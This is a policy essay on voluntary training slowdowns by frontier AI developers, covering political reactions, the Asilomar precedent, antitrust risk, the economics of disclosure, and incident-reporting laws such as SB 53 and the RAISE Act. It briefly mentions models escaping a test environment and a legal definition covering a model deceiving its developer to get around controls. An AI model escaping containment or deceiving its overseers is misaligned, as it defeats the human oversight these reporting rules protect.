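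Bessent's argument resembles the racing view, but it doesn't show that a slowdown made the United States race harder. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run eleven days earlier, so he was rejecting the idea of a pause while developers were asking for restraint. The administration had already largely resisted binding rules on AI. His remark would support the racing view only if a company's slowdown had led to a change, such as a new spending programme or quicker permits for data centres.

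Bessent did take the danger seriously. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reported that banks feared an outage that would stop them sending money, and that advanced models had made this fear worse. A week after his remark about China, members of both parties raised worries about AI when he testified to a House committee (Williams, 2026, *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing*). Bessent seems to have accepted that the models were dangerous and concluded that America needed better defences and a bigger lead. This is a problem for the warning view, because more proof of danger might only strengthen such an official's conclusion.

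On 26 September, the day after OpenAI's pause became news, Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" and that people he did not name wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". The Associated Press, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, noted that he thought fears of AI were overblown. He, too, was restating a position, and it stayed the same even though one of the country's leading developers had just stopped training its latest models out of caution. He was willing to exchange information with China and, three days later, to sign a voluntary accord, but not to limit the pace of AI development.

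A voluntary slowdown can give officials an argument for leaving companies alone. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. If they can slow down on their own, there is less reason to pass a law. Plattner drew the opposite conclusion in October, calling the industry's voluntary commitments inadequate (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor*).

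Some lawmakers also discount restraint because they see companies lobbying against rules. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that technology companies had long said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. He did not directly address pauses, but his complaint applies to them.

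### Replies to the November delay

The day after Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay, EU digital ministers met in Brussels with AI safety on the agenda. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said governments must act if even one head of a frontier laboratory publishes an essay like Amodei's. He wanted the EU to promote an international agreement. Le Hénanff said Europe should help create the rules, even if other parts of the world thought AI safety was none of its business.

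Other officials reached different conclusions. Dariusz Standerski, a Polish deputy minister, said legislation was not the solution and asked for more investment in cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, was more concerned with Anthropic's encryption research, published at the same time, which she thought showed that Europe needed very strong cybersecurity. Germany's Karsten Wildberger said Europe should take calls for a slowdown seriously, but that the decision was not Europe's to make because it was still trying to catch up.

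This is the best evidence from 2026 that a developer's announcement can prompt officials to ask for oversight. But the ministers' reported remarks were about the essay, the calls to slow down and the encryption finding, not the six weeks Anthropic said it was giving up. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* also reported that Hungary had proposed compulsory independent evaluators before the meeting. Its minister therefore already wanted much of what he asked for.

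In September, the EU reacted to an essay by Amodei before he had announced any delay in training. Two days after he first called on companies to slow down, The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms* reported that the EU wanted developers to prove that they met its safety requirements before they could operate there. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen also pledged to curtail AI, though Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) treated the pledge with some doubt. If the EU responds in much the same way whether or not an essay comes with a delay, the delay adds little.

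In Washington, Representative Greg Casar replied to the November essay within hours. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," he wrote, in a post that Common Dreams reproduced in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He and Senator Bernie Sanders already had a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, and Casar used the occasion to promote it. The Associated Press's account of the delay, carried by WPXI, quoted no official. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic. It was early to expect more, since a new Congress was about to be seated and the old one had little time left to pass anything.

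### The biologists who stopped in 1974

In biology, restraint by researchers has led to oversight before. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Other scientists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg put the experiment off. His decision contributed to a conference on laboratory hazards in January 1973, but the government wrote no rules, and other laboratories kept working. Later that year Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues published a practical way to make bacteria copy recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources.

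The next pause came in July 1974, when Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The group acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated any harm.

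They also asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee to study the risks and write guidelines. NIH did so on 7 October, about ten weeks after the letter. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions that matched the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, almost two years after the letter. As far as anyone knows, scientists respected the moratorium in the meantime.

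This pause led to oversight without an accident to prompt it, which none of the 2026 slowdowns clearly did. Berg's two decisions help explain why. When he stopped alone, others could carry on and publish first. But once he and the field's other leaders stopped together and asked everyone else to join them, a scientist who complied lost little ground, and one who didn't would have had trouble publishing the results or facing colleagues.

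The biologists could also explain their fears in full. Any competent specialist could follow the argument in the letter, and it revealed no commercial secrets. A frontier AI developer that publishes its reasons for holding back may reveal a method its rivals can use.

NIH was in an unusually strong position to respond because it funded much of the country's biomedical research and could make its guidelines a condition of that funding without waiting for Congress. Congress later considered a law extending the rules to private companies but never passed one, though companies generally followed the guidelines voluntarily. Frontier AI developers are mostly private companies with their own money, and Amodei was asking for the kind of law that Congress failed to pass for biotechnology.

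Even with these advantages, NIH needed ten weeks just to set up its committee, while Anthropic's delay could end after six weeks. A developer waiting for a government to write rules might have to pause for a year or more, and no developer in 2026 was that far ahead of its American rivals.

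## Keeping a slowdown quiet, and what that costs

A developer that doubts governments will act in time, and fears that rivals will take advantage of a pause, may prefer to slow down without telling anyone. It would still give up part of its lead, but if the slowdown stayed secret, it would send no signal, helpful or harmful, to rivals or governments.

### The case for silence

Rivals can learn from an announced pause, but not from a secret one, that an advance is possible or that the developer thinks it is ahead. In the rough calculation based on Armstrong's model, secrecy made a pause safer when competitors were close together but more dangerous when they were far apart, so this argument for secrecy applies mainly to developers with close competitors.

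Staying quiet about a slowdown also keeps information from thieves. When Anthropic gave its reason for a delay, thieves could tell that the company was not yet satisfied with its defences, which were still protecting its existing models.

Customers and investors give a developer another reason to keep a slowdown quiet. A business choosing an AI supplier for the coming year might pick a rival if it heard that the next Claude would be late. Lenders have reason to worry too. Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud computing agreements lasting seven to ten years, and cannot cancel most of them. It must pay for that computing power whether or not it trains anything. Its bonds were rated one notch below investment grade. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reported that investors were pressing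 AI companies to release new models, and that Anthropic's shares had dipped below their initial price of $83 the week before Amodei's essay.

A quiet slowdown is also easier to end. When a company ends a public pause, journalists, employees and officials will ask what has changed. The honest answer may be that the company fixed a fault it can't describe, or that a rival caught up. If nobody knew about the pause, the company can restart as soon as its engineers think they have solved the problem.

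Being able to pause quietly could make a company more willing to stop. Suppose a test result has a 10% chance of pointing to a real danger, and the company would lose 20 units by ignoring a real danger. Carrying on then has an expected loss of 2 units. If the company would lose 1 unit by pausing for a week, it will stop. If it also has to announce the pause, and would lose another 3 units through lost customers and bad headlines, it will carry on. People who want companies to stop at the first sign of trouble therefore have some reason to let them do so quietly, at least for short pauses.

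### What competition law allows

Company lawyers may also advise saying little. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against their harms, but they normally condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for it. A joint pause could fall into that category because, as Felstead explains, it is formally an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. A company that pauses alone raises little concern because it has made no agreement.

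Felstead examines a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause work on it, and other developers would hear of the failure and pause work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself under public pressure, and high if they all sign an agreement to pause. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. The notices, checks and penalties that would make a joint pause effective would also help prove that the companies had an agreement.

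Safety may not be an adequate defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

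Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". Nobody accepted, so there was no agreement for Section 1 of the Sherman Act to prohibit. But the Federal Trade Commission can use its separate power over unfair methods of competition to act against an "invitation to collude" even if nobody accepts it.

Such an invitation can be public. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, told analysts on an earnings call that the company would end a price war if its only rival left its customers alone. The FTC treated this as an invitation to the rival. It had earlier brought a case against Stone Container, which made cardboard for boxes. Stone Container had stopped production at some of its mills and, according to the FTC, used private conversations and public statements to encourage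 its competitors to join a price rise. Both companies settled, so neither case shows what a court would have decided.

Like these invitations, Anthropic's statement depended on what competitors did and concerned how much the company would produce. But it was also addressed to governments and the public, it proposed nothing about prices, and it committed Anthropic to very little. An FTC case over it seems possible but unlikely. A precise offer would be riskier. If Anthropic promised to extend its 14-day wait once a rival adopted the same wait, the FTC could more easily call the promise an invitation. Private talks would be riskier still, because the companies couldn't say they were informing the public.

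Competition law discourages companies from bargaining over slowdowns, but gives a company little reason to hide one it chose alone. Felstead would prefer a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he thinks one is unlikely soon. However, the Justice Department and the FTC have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and several respondents asked them to protect work on AI safety.

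### When people treat silence as bad news

Silence protects a company only if outsiders don't draw conclusions from it. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that outsiders often should. Their argument applies when a company has information that it can prove at no cost and cannot lie about, and its audience knows it has that information.

Suppose a company's next model is equally likely to be on schedule, six weeks late or twelve weeks late, and investors who knew which would value its shares at 100, 90 or 80. Investors who knew nothing would pay the average of 90, so a company that is on schedule will prove it and get 100. Investors then realise that a silent company must be late, and offer only 85. A company that is six weeks late therefore does better to admit it and get 90. Only a company that is twelve weeks late now has nothing to gain from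 speaking, so investors conclude that a silent company is twelve weeks late and pay 80.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the result weakens if investors don't know whether the company has anything to disclose. Suppose only half of companies have a fixed schedule they could show to anyone, and those without one are worth 90. A silent company might be twelve weeks late or have no schedule. Investors should pay 87.5 for it, so a company that is twelve weeks late gains 7.5 by keeping quiet. If only one company in ten has a fixed schedule, a silent company is worth about 89.6, and investors learn almost nothing from its silence.

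Disclosure may also have a cost, which Robert Verrecchia analysed in 1983. If showing investors the schedule also helped rivals, and this cost the company 8, a company on schedule would still disclose, because 92 is better than the 85 it would get by staying silent. But a company six weeks late would be left with 82 after disclosing, so it would stay silent.

AI training usually meets both of these conditions for silence to work. Outsiders seldom know when a run is due to begin, and publishing the schedule would help rivals. But a company can lose this protection by saying publicly what it will do. Amodei named January as the new start for pretraining, so if February passes with no news, people will have good reason to suspect that Anthropic has extended the delay. OpenAI has promised to keep publishing its perplexity scores and would attract attention if it stopped.

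### The physicist who noticed the missing papers

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov learned of a secret by noticing what scientists had stopped publishing. Two years earlier, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron, and had announced this in an American journal, *Physical Review*. In early 1942, while serving in the air force near Voronezh, Flyorov went to the city's university library to see how foreign physicists had responded.

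Flyorov found no response. He also noticed that the leading American researchers on nuclear fission, who had published a great deal about it in 1939 and 1940, had stopped writing about it. He concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb. He wrote to Soviet officials and then, in April, to Stalin, urging that the Soviet Union build one too.

Flyorov was right. From 1940 American physicists had asked journals to hold back papers on fission so that Germany could not use them. This hid the results, but anyone who knew the field could see that the papers had disappeared. Flyorov had a particular reason to look, because he expected other physicists to discuss his own discovery. He knew there should have been something to read, whereas Dye's silent companies can rely on investors not knowing whether there is anything to disclose.

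Flyorov's letter may not have made much difference. Soviet spies had already obtained detailed reports on British plans for a bomb, and these probably did more to persuade Stalin's government, which ordered work on uranium to resume that September. Flyorov could infer from the missing papers that a project probably existed, but not how to build a bomb.

Claudia Plattner, the German cybersecurity chief, reasoned similarly about the Chinese companies that had stopped updating their open models. A slowdown at Anthropic or OpenAI would be harder to detect from what they stop publishing, because both already publish little about how they train their models. A late model could be a clue, but models are late for many reasons.

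Cases from 2026 suggest that companies can keep a slowdown from the public for weeks. Anthropic kept its halt to external cybersecurity evaluations quiet for 39 days and its hold on Claude Mythos quiet for about two months. Rivals may have known sooner, because researchers move between these companies and have friends at others. A company that learned of a competitor's pause this way would have little reason to mention it.

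### What silence costs

When slowdowns are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its promise to slow down. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, sometimes requires it to delay. If it did so secretly, outsiders couldn't distinguish that from breaking its promise and carrying on. Companies that keep such promises get no credit and those that break them escape blame, so outsiders have less reason to believe either.

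Secrecy also leaves the decision to restart to the people who may gain most from restarting. Outsiders learned that OpenAI had paused its long-horizon model only when it was too late to object to the restart. Any employees who thought the company was restarting too soon would have had to argue their case without outside help.

Other developers may go on running the same risk. NDTV reported that Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected when its models escaped from a test environment before the halt to evaluations. But the prospectus did not name the outside partner in the tests, so other developers could not tell from it whether they were using the same partner.

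The year's public reports had given other developers some warning, because Anthropic's incidents became known in late July. But for most of the 39 days, they didn't know that Anthropic had considered the problem serious enough to stop testing. If two other developers had each run five similar tests in that time, with a 5% chance of a model escaping in each test, the chance of at least one more escape would have been about 40%. If the news had persuaded both developers to stop as well, they would have avoided that risk.

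When a developer keeps a slowdown quiet, officials lose time to prepare. The heads of the big American banks met officials about Claude Mythos only in the week Anthropic announced it. If Anthropic had told officials about the hold when it began, and officials had then warned the banks, the banks could have started looking for weaknesses up to two months earlier.

### What the law makes companies disclose

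Several laws require AI developers to report serious incidents, but hardly any mention slowdowns.

| Law | What leads to disclosure | Deadline | Who learns | Does it cover a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury | State officials | Only indirectly |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | State officials | Only indirectly |
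| EU AI Act | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Only as a response to an incident |
| Whistleblower protections | An employee's concern about a danger or a breach of the law | None | Mainly authorities | Only if it involves such a danger or breach |
| US securities law | A share sale, a regular report or a listed event | Quarterly and annual reports; usually four business days for listed events | Everyone | Sometimes, if it matters to investors |

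SB 53 sets a high threshold for an incident. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the theft or alteration of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, counts only if someone is killed or injured. The definition also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage. An incident without actual harm counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

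The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so it would probably meet the definition only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company in that way. A pause to prevent such an attack is even less likely to meet it, because the developer would have no incident to report.

Other parts of SB 53 come closer to requiring disclosure of a slowdown. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change to it within 30 days. If the developer commits in its framework to pause in certain circumstances, it breaks the law by carrying on. But the developer writes the framework, and doesn't have to announce when it has paused. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. A summary might reveal that the developer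 had restricted a dangerous model, but the public can't obtain it through California's public records law.

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could therefore face a penalty for announcing a fake pause, but usually not for hiding a real one. The law requires a public report on a new model's risks only when the developer deploys it, so holding the model back postpones the report.

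New York's law uses nearly the same definition of an incident but allows less time to report one. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer has 72 hours from when it determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident happened. The office that receives the summaries must agree to any change in their schedule and can share them with other government bodies. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Failing to follow the company's own framework counts as a violation. Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

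The EU's AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads, for example, to a death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report such incidents along with "possible corrective measures". A developer that paused training in response to one would probably have to mention the pause. A precautionary delay like Anthropic's would not count as a serious incident. The Act also requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed a set amount of training computation. The Commission may therefore know about some planned runs in advance, but the Act doesn't expressly require a developer to say that it has postponed one.

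Whistleblower laws help most when a company is lying or taking a serious risk. SB 53 protects employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who only knew that the training schedule had changed might not be covered. An employee who told a newspaper about a lawful, cautious pause would get little help from the law. Employees can also report suspected securities fraud to federal regulators. This would cover a company that lied to investors about a delay, but not one that legally kept quiet about it.

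Securities law comes closest to requiring companies to disclose a slowdown, though it doesn't make a listed company publish everything investors would like to know. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over half-truths but not over pure silence under the part of the main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements. A company must still describe the main risks to its business when it sells shares, and its regular reports must discuss known events that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on its results.

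The rule on half-truths may explain why Anthropic's delay appeared in its prospectus. The filing warned that the company's models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If Anthropic had already postponed a run because its protections were not ready, describing the problem only as a possibility could have misled investors.

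A later delay might stay hidden for longer. Listed companies must report certain events within days, including a cyberattack that matters to investors. A theft of model weights could qualify, but a delay to prevent theft is not one of those events. Anthropic might therefore be able to wait until its next quarterly or annual report, or say nothing if the delay was too small to matter to investors. Employees who knew of an important delay could not legally trade the company's shares until the delay became public, so a company that pays its staff partly in shares may find it inconvenient to keep one secret for long. Developers that don't sell shares to the public have fewer reporting duties.

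### Telling some people first

A developer could privately notify a government body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as soon as it slowed down. It could explain what it had stopped, why, and what would allow it to restart. Officials would then have time to prepare, without investors or thieves learning anything.

The institute could also warn other developers without naming the source. American aviation has worked this way since 1976. Pilots and other staff send confidential reports of mistakes and near-accidents to NASA, which removes identifying details and alerts the industry to hazards. California and New York will publish anonymised summaries of AI incidents, but only once a year, and a developer might need a warning within days.

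A confidential notice would let officials question a decision to restart, but the public wouldn't know whether they had. The notice might also encourage a government to race, because the government would learn before anyone else that a company might have a very powerful model. An official who agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that America could not pause might respond by asking how soon the company could start again.

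The developer could instead tell its embedded evaluators immediately. The evaluators could compare the decision with the company's safety policy and later check whether the company had met its own conditions for restarting. Governments and rivals would learn nothing. The public would have to rely on what the evaluators' contract let them publish, which can be very little, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show.

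A short quarterly statement on whether the company had kept its commitments would give the public some information. It shouldn't include a line saying that the company had not slowed down, because readers would notice if a later statement omitted it, just as Flyorov noticed the missing papers.

California may eventually require something of this kind. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the state passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors but don't require any developer to be audited. Governor Gavin Newsom then issued an order that raised the possibility of placing state-approved verifiers inside frontier companies. The order also asked for recommendations on expanding incident reporting by 16 November (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). On 18 November, the state announced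 its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A reporting rule that covered slowdowns prompted by safety concerns, as well as incidents, would close the largest gap in SB 53.

A developer could disclose a slowdown a fixed time after it began, so that everyone would eventually learn of it. Security researchers often disclose software flaws after a set delay. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. With a 90-day delay, the public would learn of a six-week slowdown about seven weeks after it ended. With a 30-day delay, they would learn of it 12 days before it was due to end, in time to question the restart. The shorter delay would give rivals more recent information, but the developer could still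 keep the technical details secret.

The delay before publication would have to be the same for every slowdown, because a company that could choose would probably publish the flattering ones early and the embarrassing ones late. Even with a fixed delay, the public couldn't tell whether the company had left one out unless an evaluator kept a full list.

These arrangements would work best together. A developer could tell its evaluators and a government institute on the day it slowed down, and the public 30 days later. If it wanted to restart sooner, it could first ask the evaluators for a written opinion, to be published with the public announcement. It would then know that outsiders would eventually see any advice it had ignored. But it could still restart against that advice unless a law gave someone else the power to stop it.
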